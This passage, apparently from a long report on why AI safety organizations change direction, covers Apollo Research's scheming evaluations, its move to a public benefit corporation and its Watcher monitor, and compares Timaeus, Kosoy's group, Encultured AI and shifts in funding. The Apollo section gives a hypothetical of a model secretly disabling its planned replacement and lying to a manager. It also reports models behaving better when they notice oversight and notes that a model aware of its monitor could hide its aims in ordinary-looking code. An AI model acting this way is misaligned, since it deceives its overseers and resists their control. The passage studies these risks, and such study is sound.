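| Squeezes 40 inputs through 10 internal dimensions | Components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but were about 6.5% too small |
| Computes 100 functions with 50 neurons | A matching component for every function, though some components also did part of another function's work |
| Computes 100 functions with 50 neurons spread over two layers | Similar components that spanned both layers, with more of them mixing two functions |

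In a test inspired by Redwood's causal scrubbing, the team deleted half of the 100-function network's components at a time. The output hardly changed when the deleted components were irrelevant to the input, but the error rose sharply when they included the relevant ones. This was a real success, because a network with twice as many functions as neurons can't give each function its own neuron.

But the method was far from ready for the models Apollo wanted to audit. Each component could take up as much memory as the entire network, and in the worst case the total memory grew with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that would mean storing around 10¹⁸ numbers. The method also worked only with carefully chosen settings, including how many components should be active at once. On a toy network, the researchers could keep adjusting the settings until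 the mechanisms they expected appeared. They couldn't do this with a commercial model, because nobody knows which mechanisms to expect in one.

The team soon improved on this method. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called it "impractical" and replaced its large components with much smaller pieces. They tested which pieces mattered by weakening them at random. The new method needed less computation, was more stable, and worked on networks where the old one had failed, but these were still toy models.

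Another Apollo project came closer to the founding plan because it worked with real language models. Researchers used simple detectors, called probes, to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), early results suggested that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough on their own.

### The end of the interpretability team

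When Apollo published that update on December 13, 2024, it still planned to expand its interpretability work. Its leaders were "cautiously optimistic" about splitting up parameters. They thought most interpretability researchers were following the AI companies' choice of topics, and that the field needed a strong group outside those companies with its own ideas. They wanted Apollo to be that group and were looking for a large funder. Similar arguments about neglected work had led people to found alignment organizations.

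Less than six months later, the team was no longer at Apollo. On June 3, 2025, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* as a researcher at Goodfire who had "recently left" Apollo. Sharkey's January paper still listed an Apollo address, so he probably left between February and May. *Our blog*, Apollo Research's dated list of updates, has no entry announcing the change.

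Sharkey gave the fullest explanation on The Cognitive Revolution. He said Apollo's people had decided that the organization would do better to "double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch". He said everyone agreed this was the right step, and that he remained somewhat involved with Apollo. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq went with him to Goodfire to continue the same research. Goodfire was a natural choice because Sharkey had earlier introduced two of its founders to each other. Stefan Heimersheim, another lead contributor to the January paper, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI and later to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile *Stefan Heimersheim*.

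Sharkey was speaking as a Goodfire employee on good terms with his old colleagues, so he had little reason to mention any quarrel or shortage of money. But his account fits what people did next. The researchers who knew the work best kept doing it, so they had not concluded that it was failing. By May 2026, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey had applied a descendant of the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026).

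Money probably contributed as well. In April 2025, Goodfire announced on its blog a $50 million funding round for interpretability research. The podcast's host suggested that private capital gave Goodfire an advantage over an organization funded by philanthropy, especially in paying for computing power, and Sharkey agreed completely. Apollo was in no danger of closing. At the end of 2024, it had kept an average of nine months' expenses in reserve, above its own minimum of six. But its leaders were spending much of their time raising money, wanted to raise its uncompetitive salaries, and had not found the large, recurring donations they sought.

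### Testing whether models can scheme

Apollo's evaluations team, meanwhile, had produced results that companies and governments could use immediately. The team studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In December 2024 Apollo reported on tests of several leading models, including OpenAI's o1, which it had examined before release. More than one could scheme "in context", meaning in pursuit of a goal the model picks up from its instructions or surroundings during the test.

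In a hypothetical test of this kind, evaluators tell a model to keep a factory's output as high as possible, and its files include a plan to replace the model with a more cautious system. If the model secretly disables the replacement and tells the manager that nothing has happened, it has schemed. This result would show that the model can deceive people when it has a reason to, but not that it has hidden aims of its own in ordinary use.

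Even so, the finding had practical consequences. Apollo's researchers had worked out three arguments a developer could use to show that scheming would not lead to disaster:

1. The model cannot reason well enough to scheme.
2. It can scheme, but cannot do serious harm by doing so.
3. It could do serious harm, but the developer's safeguards would stop it.

Apollo concluded that developers could no longer rely on the first argument in general. It recommended that they monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models for signs of scheming. In response to this result, it also planned evaluations for the second argument, such as testing whether a model could hide a flaw in another AI system while training it, and then evaluations of the safeguards themselves.

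Demand grew quickly, and by the end of 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Part of its income that year came from contracts with governments and AI companies, whereas METR does not accept money from AI companies. Apollo reports in *About Apollo*, its account of its own history, that it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025.

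That year Apollo and OpenAI also studied whether developers could change frontier models to make them scheme less. In any such study, a model may behave better because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that models can start to reason extensively about human oversight during normal training, without anyone intending it, and that they appear more aligned when they do.

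Some invented numbers show how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of tests when it is not thinking about oversight, and in 2 percent when it is. Before extra training, it thinks about oversight in 10 percent of tests, and afterward in 60 percent:

- Before: 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.2%
- After: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%

The measured rate of misbehavior halves, but the model is as likely as before to misbehave when it does not expect to be watched.

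The founders had wanted interpretability for this situation, but by the time it arrived Apollo no longer had an interpretability team. Apollo could still read the models' written reasoning, but it expected that reasoning to become less legible and less faithful to what the models were doing. It responded by changing its research again. By May 2026 its first priority was a "Science of Scheming", the study of whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether attempts to train those preferences away will fail. One possible cause it is studying is reinforcement learning on long tasks, which might reward subtle deception, rule-breaking and gathering resources. Evaluations became the second priority, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

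### The conversion of January 2026

Apollo took more than two years to settle its legal form. When it launched in 2023, it expected to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, after 6 to 12 months, but did not yet know whether it would remain a nonprofit. In late 2024, its new American foundation obtained nonprofit status, and Apollo planned to leave Rethink Priorities early the next year. On January 20, 2026, Apollo announced that it was moving from its fiscal sponsor into a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026).

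The company said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also thought that safety research needed to expand greatly, and that AI safety would become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. It said it would keep expanding its research while a separate team built products. Philanthropy would still fund part of its governance work and some of its research.

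The investment firm 50Y led the seed round, as it had for Elicit. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to accept, but it did not announce how much it raised. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm, a safeguard similar to one Elicit and Ought had used. Unlike Ought, which also named the independent board members who approved its sale, Apollo did not say in its announcement who had represented the nonprofit's interests.

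Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and must put the mission first. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six, a second seat will be reserved for a mission director. Mission directors would still hold only a third of the seats, and Apollo did not mention giving them a veto. They can raise objections, but they would need support from other directors to stop the company from doing something profitable but unhelpful. Apollo said it was working on further protections.

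Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit. The remaining money was to go toward the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting others' work on evaluations, scheming or the governance of AI systems that escape human control.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Hobbhahn published a personal defense of the commercial route, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), alongside the announcement. He took artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean systems that can carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. In his view, a company should sell safety products only if improving the product for customers also makes such systems safer. Otherwise, he wrote, starting the company is "an actively bad idea", because the new incentives will draw it toward less useful work.

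He thought monitoring was the clearest case in which the two aims coincide. Businesses want to know when an AI agent leaks private data, and much of what a monitoring company learns from catching leaks should help it catch a scheming model. Customers also supply far more real examples of failure than a research group could collect. He added that investors can usually provide money for computing faster than philanthropists can. He expected that an organization could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027.

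As Hobbhahn acknowledged, this argument depends on lessons from current systems carrying over to much more capable ones. That is in some tension with Apollo's own research, which starts from the expectation that future models will be much harder to align and better at recognizing oversight. The two positions are compatible if monitors mostly check what agents do, since the code an agent writes and the commands it runs may stay readable even if its reasoning does not. However, a model that knows how the monitor works could still hide its aims in ordinary-looking code.

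Hobbhahn also described how a company like his might go wrong. It could begin with safety evaluations and end up selling tests of ability, or environments for training more capable models, because AI companies pay more for them. Or it could find that AI companies are too small a market and build unrelated products for other businesses. He worried about motivated reasoning, because a founder can nearly always find an argument that a profitable choice will help safety in the long run.

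Some readers of *The case for AGI safety products* questioned the product. One, who was also considering building monitors, feared that they would mainly make AI more reliable for business, and therefore make powerful models more profitable to develop. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful. But he thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at AI companies work on full-time, and said that Apollo had considered this carefully before deciding. The reader answered that higher profits would still encourage investment in those models. In his reply, Hobbhahn discussed what AI companies learn from monitors, but largely left open how monitors affect investment.

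### The product and Apollo's work in late 2026

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It can block actions in real time and lets companies review what their agents have done. It looks for everyday security problems, such as leaked passwords, and for failures closer to the danger Apollo was founded to study, such as attempts to escape oversight. The company planned to start with businesses that were leaders in building or using agents, then sell to a wider market. That is close to the path Hobbhahn warned about, so it matters whether Apollo keeps working on the rarer failures once most customers are paying for help with the common ones.

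The monitoring team also does research and publishes some of it so that AI companies can improve their own systems. In a 2026 recruiting post, Apollo Research reported that it had successfully red-teamed an Anthropic system called auto-mode. It advertised several jobs for engineers to work on Watcher and said a shortage of people was the main obstacle to its monitoring work. It had opened an office in San Francisco, which had three people in May, and aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned to open an office in Washington in June.

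On September 30, Apollo Research published a post about Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate, where he warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Around the same time, Apollo began arguing for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the same access as its employees and report publicly on its safety claims. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo's founders had also expected in 2023 to need deeper access, but they had planned to use it with their own interpretability tools.

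### Was the change planned, commercial or forced by slow research?

The original plan allowed for both changes. The founders had said that they might stop working on interpretability if it wasn't succeeding, and that they might become a PBC. But this doesn't explain why Apollo made the changes. The plan also included a strong argument for keeping interpretability, which was that capable models would learn to fool behavioral tests, and Apollo's later findings strengthened that argument.

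Slow research is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. When Apollo's team left in 2025, its most original work had succeeded only on toy networks, and the probes had not seemed reliable enough to use alone. That December, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team at Google DeepMind had also turned to more modest goals. However, Apollo published no negative result before its team left. Its last public statement on the subject was hopeful, and the researchers made substantial progress within a year at their new employer.

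Demand from AI companies would explain the timing well. Apollo tested o1 and won new partners in late 2024, then dropped interpretability within six months. Evaluations also brought in contracts, which is moderate evidence of financial pressure. But interpretability could attract money too, as Goodfire's $50 million showed, and Hobbhahn later included it among the fields best suited to safety products. Apollo probably had two promising programs but only enough money and management time to expand one, and chose the one that outsiders were already asking for.

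Apollo would probably have kept its interpretability team for at least another year if it had had the same research results but a grant large enough for both teams, since its leaders had just said they wanted to expand interpretability. If the team had already built a tool that reliably detected deception in commercial models, AI companies would have wanted that too, and Apollo would have had little reason to choose between interpretability and evaluations. By Apollo's own account, the decision to become a public benefit corporation depended more directly on demand and the wish to grow. The state of interpretability is a harder explanation to support, because the interpretability team had left months earlier.

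## Smaller organizations that kept their founding direction or left alignment work

Apollo's leaders were spending much of their time raising money before the interpretability team left, but the leaders of most small nonprofits do the same. Fundraising pressure cannot by itself explain why some organizations change their agenda if it is just as common among those that keep theirs. Checking whether it is requires studying both groups.

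Suppose five of six organizations that changed course had worried about money beforehand. If five of six that stayed on course had too, the worry doesn't help explain the change. If only two of those six had, the worry was 2.5 times as common among the organizations that changed, and money becomes a more likely cause.

ARC kept its founding direction and continues its theory work. Two smaller groups, Timaeus and the one around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, also kept their direction, while Encultured AI, a small company, left alignment work. These cases are too few to give reliable frequencies, but they can rule out some simple explanations. The comparison is also incomplete, because groups that kept their agenda until they ran out of money tend to leave few records.

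### Timaeus and the shape of learning

Timaeus, a nonprofit launched in October 2023, aims to understand how a model's training data determines what the model learns and how it will behave in new situations. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, helped start its research agenda. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), he compared AI to the steam engine, which people had to understand scientifically to prevent disasters.

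The group's main tool is singular learning theory. AXRP episode 31 (2024), an interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. A Bayesian learner considers many possible solutions at once and shifts its belief toward the ones that fit the data.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. Many different settings can give almost the same loss, and the regions they form vary in shape. The theory treats a solution as simpler if the region around it shrinks slowly as the limit on acceptable loss is tightened. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the region shrinks.

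In a toy network with one parameter, *w*, and a loss of *w*², making the standard 10,000 times stricter narrows the valley 100 times. If the loss is *w*⁴, the valley narrows only 10 times. The coefficient is the exponent that links the two numbers, which is 1/2 in the first case (10,000^½ = 100) and 1/4 in the second (10,000^¼ = 10). The second solution is simpler because its coefficient is lower.

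With *n* training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*.

The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy matters more as data accumulate. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Solution | Loss | λ | Score with 100 examples | Score with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.10 | 5 | 33 | 135 |
| Complicated | 0.05 | 10 | 51 | 119 |

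The learner starts with the simple solution and later switches to the complicated one. If real networks behave similarly, they should learn in distinct stages. But developers train real networks by gradient descent, a different process, so researchers had to test the prediction.

Timaeus and its academic collaborators found such stages in small language models. Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that the coefficient showed boundaries between stages even when the loss did not. The stages matched patterns in the text, such as common pairs of neighboring words. The researchers also saw parts of a network specialize in different tasks, such as matching brackets or processing code.

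Another experiment tested the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity by training small networks to predict numbers in a fixed set of tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, while networks trained on many learned a general method. Those trained on a number in between learned the general method first, then dropped it and memorized the tasks. As measured by the coefficient, memorizing became more complicated as the number of tasks grew, which would explain why networks with many tasks never switched to it.

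When Timaeus started, it said a main uncertainty was whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a sufficient scale. By early 2025 it had estimated them for models with billions of parameters, often with only a few hundred samples. Timaeus considered its main doubts about tractability settled, but acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the methods would work on the largest models or make any model safer. The basic coefficient measures only an overall amount of structure and cannot distinguish a harmful mechanism from a harmless one, so the group has been developing more detailed versions.

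Timaeus began with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight staff and around $2.5 million for the year. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants that January, totaling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy recommended. Timaeus therefore relied on one large funder for much of its money and would be in trouble if that funder stopped giving.

Timaeus has shifted its emphasis once, toward tests that examine how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. In a progress report on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, it said it had moved directly to this work partly because its proposal on the site had not raised the full amount, and partly because other projects had opened new possibilities. It worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on distinguishing memorized answers from real generalization. The two also studied how far a model can be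 compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy it.

Money influenced the order of the projects, but Timaeus had said at its launch that it would create tests of this kind and broaden its research over time. In January 2026, Timaeus still described its approach as singular learning theory and was hiring engineers and scientists to apply it.

This agenda may not be stable. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile from the research training program MATS. But his page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, also lists the announcement of Resolution, the nonprofit launched in June 2026, which suggests that he is involved there too. If he has left Timaeus, its research could change considerably even though its website has not changed.

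### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), asks the even more basic question of what anyone can prove about an agent that learns from experience but has limited time and computing power. With a good enough theory, researchers could state exactly when a method of aligning AI will work and then prove it.

Its best-known contribution is infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis may be false. MIRI singled out the framework among its public work in 2020. Standard guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead work with a range of probabilities. It finds each action's worst average result across that range and chooses the action for which that result is best.

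For example, a farmer knows only that the chance of a wet year is between 20 and 60 percent. One crop earns $100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, while another earns $45 either way. In the worst case, a 60 percent chance of a wet year, the first crop earns an average of 0.40 × $100 = $40, so the farmer plants the second. A farmer who used a single estimate of 40 percent would expect $60 from the first crop and plant that. The cautious farmer is guaranteed $45 without knowing the true chance of a wet year, but gives up income if the range is wider than it needs to be.

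This matters when two AI agents try to predict each other. The two may be equally complicated, so neither can be expected to have an exact model of the other among its hypotheses. Classical learning theory has trouble with such cases, and the group hopes to handle them with its weaker assumptions.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the research, also describes a possible alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to make an AI system reliably learn its user's values and act on them. The method is still a hypothesis, so the group has produced a mathematical framework but not yet a usable alignment method.

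*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request for money to hire a third researcher, raised nothing. In it, Kosoy named only one other team member, Alex Appel. The two had spent about $400,000 in the past year, with money from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI.

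MIRI's leaders had given up on their own agent foundations team but still helped fund closely related work elsewhere. Kosoy's researchers could continue because no single funder had to be confident enough in them to cover all their costs.

The group has kept its agenda but changed its emphasis. It now concentrates on situations with several agents, agents that reason about their own thinking, and how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts. Kosoy thinks the last topic might explain why deep learning generalizes so well, and Timaeus is studying a similar question by other means.

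### Encultured AI: from a video game to patients' records

In 2022, Encultured AI described itself as a for-profit start-up with a public benefit mission, whose main strategy was to build a platform for alignment experiments. Its chief executive, Andrew Critch, is a mathematician who was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. By his account, he became a co-founder of Encultured AI in 2021 and began working there full-time in spring 2022.

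Encultured AI's founders wanted many people to take part in their experiments, so they decided to offer a service that people would enjoy. They considered agriculture, social media, therapy, education, healthcare and video games. They almost chose healthcare, but privacy laws made it hard to get data. Only video games met all their conditions: the company could grow safely, collect useful data, avoid alarming rival governments and simulate AI systems that give people physical help (Encultured AI, August 2022).

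A week later, Encultured AI announced the game. If an experimental AI system joined the game and spoiled the fun, the system's developers would have a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. The company hoped to eventually challenge leading AI companies to build systems that could play in ways people would endorse.

Readers immediately raised two serious problems. One warned that an AI system might recognize the game as a test and behave differently elsewhere, a problem Apollo later faced in its own evaluations. Another, who had seen several amateur game projects fail, gave the founders about an 80 percent chance of giving up within a year and suggested helping existing studios with their AI in exchange for permission to run experiments.

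By late 2024 the company had moved to healthcare. In October, Critch explained why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He estimated a 35 percent chance that humanity would go extinct after losing control of an early, very capable AI system. He gave a further 50 percent chance that people would survive that stage but gradually hand over the economy to machines, and die out as industries stopped serving human needs.

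Critch thought the effective altruism movement was neglecting the second danger. He proposed strengthening businesses that exist to serve people, because they would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and could lobby for it. He preferred healthcare because it helps patients now and raises practical questions about consent and autonomy. He also thought the United States and China would be less alarmed by each other's progress in medicine than in education or entertainment, which can spread propaganda.

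This argument does not fully explain the change, because entertainment was also on Critch's list of industries that serve people, and in 2022 the founders had not considered games especially destabilizing. Critch did not say in his post how far the game had progressed or whether any experiment had failed. One reader of the original announcement asked for a postmortem so that another team could decide whether to pursue the idea, but the discussion thread contains no answer.

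Critch told a reader that patients can hire the new business to collect their medical records, research a health question and help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. The company does not train AI on sensitive patient data. This avoids the privacy problem that had counted against healthcare in 2022, but it also gives up the data that had made a consumer service useful for alignment experiments.

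Some readers doubted that healthcare companies could protect humanity this way. One asked how people would keep favorable regulations without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that people must keep some of that power, and that patients still have it as healthcare's customers. Another reader argued that machines could expand so quickly that any industry specific to humans would soon be too small to matter. In his reply to the first reader, Critch explained what he wants to preserve, but gave little reason to think that helping patients prepare better for doctors' appointments will preserve it.

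Encultured seems to have changed course because Critch's view of which problem was most neglected had changed. Nothing the founders published points to a failed experiment or a shortage of money. Critch had already moved from the control of a single AI system to the mathematics of how several interact, and then to games. By 2024 he thought loss of control was more urgent than before but much less neglected. He still spent 1 to 1.5 days a week on it, mostly through his university post and volunteer work. By August 2026 Encultured was doing business as HealthcareAgents.

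### What might keep a group on its agenda

Hoogland and Kosoy each built a career around one theory, whereas Critch looked for problems others were overlooking. Someone who looks for neglected problems has a reason to leave a field once many others are working in it. Commitment to a theory may therefore help a group stay, but it is not enough, since Soares and Yudkowsky spent years on agent foundations before they gave up on it.

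Low costs probably also help an organization keep its founding direction. Kosoy's group could pay two researchers with money from several modest sources, while Conjecture's original plan needed far more than the company could raise. But a group may also be small because funders doubt its work, as the failed appeal for a third researcher suggests. Secure funding doesn't guarantee that an organization will keep its direction either, since Redwood had it and still dropped two programs.

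Timaeus's research produces results in steps, which gave it something to show donors after little more than a year. Kosoy's group has kept its founding direction with much less practical evidence, so an organization can do this without such results.

The clearest difference is that neither Timaeus nor Kosoy's group needs customers, whereas Encultured planned from the start to attract paying players. Such a company has to make something people want before it can do its research. That plausibly put pressure on Encultured, although its founders did not give it as their reason for changing course, and MIRI left its agenda even though it had no customers. Timaeus is also only three years old, and MIRI worked on its 2014 agenda for much longer than that before dropping it.

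### When staying is the mistake

An organization can keep its agenda because the research is going well or because its staff don't know how to do anything else. The officials Merton described would have looked admirably consistent, even though they were following rules that no longer served their purpose.

How much a lack of results should count depends on when the researchers expected them. Suppose a group gives its theory a 30 percent chance of being useful, and thinks a useful theory would have a 50 percent chance of producing a practical result in any two-year period. After two years without one, the chance that the theory is useful falls to

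(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 18 percent.

After four years without a practical result, the estimate falls to about 10 percent. But if nobody expected one for ten years, the estimate would still be 30 percent. Researchers can keep a lack of results from counting against almost any theory by setting the expected date far enough in the future.

Timaeus is easier to judge because it set dates. In early 2025 it aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. The three papers featured on its website in January 2026 were about the influence of individual training examples, the compression of networks and stages in reinforcement learning. The compression paper fits one of the projects Timaeus had promised, but none of the three summaries describes making a leading model safer. One missed target would be weak evidence against the agenda. The case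 would be much stronger if outside testers found that simpler methods did the same jobs, as Redwood found with interpretability, and Timaeus continued without offering a new argument.

Kosoy's group would have to find warning signs in its mathematics. One would be a series of theorems whose assumptions get no closer to describing any system that people build. Another would be new researchers who learn the theory well and then choose to work on something else. Kosoy's funding request lists an unsuccessful research direction among the likely causes of failure, but it does not explain how the group would recognize one.

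A small chance of a major result may justify donors spending $400,000 a year for many years. But staying with the same direction also takes up the time of researchers who can do this mathematics and could be working on a more promising alignment problem.

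## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Money explains Conjecture's change of course fairly well but hardly explains MIRI's. The table applies the same six tests to one main change at each organization. "Supported" means the answer, taken alone, suggests that evidence caused the change. "Contradicted" means it suggests pressure or another cause. "Unknown" means the record contains no answer or supports both readings.

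| Organization and change | Failure criterion | Earlier result | Timing of money | Pay of new work | People who left | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: research to policy (2024) | Unknown | Supported | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Unknown |
| Ought: experiments to a product (2020–21) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Supported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redwood: out of interpretability (2023) | Unknown | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Unknown | Supported |
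| ARC: new approach to latent knowledge | Supported | Supported | Unknown | Supported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Conjecture: many bets to one agenda (2023) | Unknown | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Apollo: out of interpretability (2025) | Unknown | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |

### The answers that matter most

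Of the possible causes, the evidence is strongest against money in MIRI's case. MIRI had years of reserves and moved to work that it wasn't sure anyone would fund. The failure it admitted in 2020 is weaker evidence about why it changed course, because that failure was in its secret program, not in the agent foundations work that it ended in 2024.

Redwood's rethink came a month after the FTX collapse, but the timing is probably a coincidence, because Open Philanthropy was still paying most of Redwood's costs. Conjecture's earlier disappointing research is less convincing as a reason for its change of course, because its leaders reported it only after months of trouble raising money.

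Apollo's five contradictions rest on about three facts, so its row is less damning than it looks. First, AI companies wanted evaluations, which explains both answers about money. Second, Goodfire was willing to pay for the interpretability work, which explains the answers about people who left and about other groups. Third, and most important, Apollo reported no failure before its team left.

At MIRI, Conjecture and Apollo, researchers who left continued the work their employer was giving up. This is weaker evidence for the old agendas than it seems, because people who drop a subject rarely announce it, and specialists have good reasons to keep using the skills they have.

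Only ARC had anything like a failure criterion, its rule that a single convincing counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. Redwood would have found such a criterion harder to write, because its experiments could also fail through bad execution.

### Six years of funding

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest donor to AI safety, so its grants are a useful guide to how easily organizations could fund alignment research. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (October 2021) asked for projects on measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. In April 2022 the foundation recommended $16.6 million for such projects, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). The interpretability recipients included researchers at Northeastern, Princeton and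 Stanford.

Then the money shifted toward evaluations. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counts the foundation's technical grants excluding evaluations:

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68 percent of the technical grants counted for 2024. The analyst sorted most grants by name alone and expected errors. A large multi-year grant can also inflate the total for the year it was awarded.

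The fall does not prove that the foundation had lost interest in other research. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, said it had too few people to assess proposals and had found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. The changes of course may also have caused some of the fall, since an organization that ends a research program stops asking for money to run it.

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents, and by July 2024 it had spent $25 million on such tests. It named METR's tasks as an example of suitable work, so METR had begun this work before the call. The foundation also disclosed that Cotra, who led the call, was married to Christiano, whose organization had incubated METR. In a field this small, funders and researchers can change each other's minds without a grant.

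Philanthropic funding then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. These totals also cover security and fieldbuilding, which includes training new researchers, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier series. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the foundation's technical team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025.

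Governments and investors also contributed money. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that by February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 projects in eight countries. Meanwhile, investors were funding tools that monitor AI systems in use. Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026) describes one example.

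| Period | Money | Changes of course |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to October 2022 | Open Philanthropy's technical grants peak, and FTX's Future Fund starts giving | Redwood enters interpretability, and Ought rebuilds Elicit around scientific papers |
| November 2022 to June 2023 | FTX collapses | Conjecture chooses one agenda, and Redwood leaves interpretability |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | Grants move toward evaluations | Ought's staff move to Elicit, METR leaves ARC, and MIRI turns to policy |
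| 2025 | Coefficient Giving doubles its total, and Goodfire raises $50 million | Apollo's interpretability team leaves |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to give over $1 billion, and investors back monitoring firms | Apollo becomes a public benefit corporation |

### Which changes coincide with money

The clearest cluster of changes came after FTX collapsed. Conjecture and Redwood both lost a backer that month and changed course within about half a year. Only Conjecture changed because of the loss, since it could not afford the range of bets its leaders still preferred.

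Ought also belongs in this cluster. FTX's Future Fund awarded it $5 million in 2022 to build Elicit, and ten months after FTX collapsed, Elicit left Ought so that it could raise money from investors. The board did not give the loss of a donor as a reason, but the timing makes it more likely that a shortage of grants contributed to the decision.

No event on the timeline would have pushed MIRI into policy in January 2024. Apollo's decision in 2025 went against the trend in grants. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million across 21 areas. Seven of these were about making models more transparent, and one was for alternatives to the sparse-coding methods most interpretability researchers were using. Apollo's team was developing such an alternative when it left.

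So a general lack of money for interpretability is a poor explanation. Apollo may still have been unable to find a grant large enough to run two teams well, because the call's grants would typically be at most $5 million and decisions took months.

Apollo became a company the same year that Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its spending. Scarce donations therefore don't fully explain that change either, though Apollo must have made its plans before most of the new money appeared. Luthien, another nonprofit that converted in 2026, complained that grants moved more slowly than the market for tools to manage coding agents. It had also joined a startup program that accepted only for-profit companies. The complaint about speed became less convincing later that year, when Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after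 the first conversation.

Before 2026, an organization that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) turned down had few other sources of funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are partly guesses, lists about $550 million in donations for 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient. Its forecasts for 2026 imply that Coefficient's share will fall to just over half, mainly because they include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so evaluators who test OpenAI's models might lose some independence by accepting its money.

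Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, about five times what Redwood had received for its own work by spring 2023. The foundation also encourages grantees to propose bigger plans. If Grimes and colleagues are right that plentiful money can weaken an organization's focus on its core work, Redwood's growth now carries that risk.

### Hiring and the move to new work

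None of the six changes happened mainly because an organization lacked staff for its founding agenda. MIRI had nearly met its hiring target when its second program failed. Redwood dismissed people, and many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after it had chosen a new agenda. Hiring probably had more influence on what the organizations did next.

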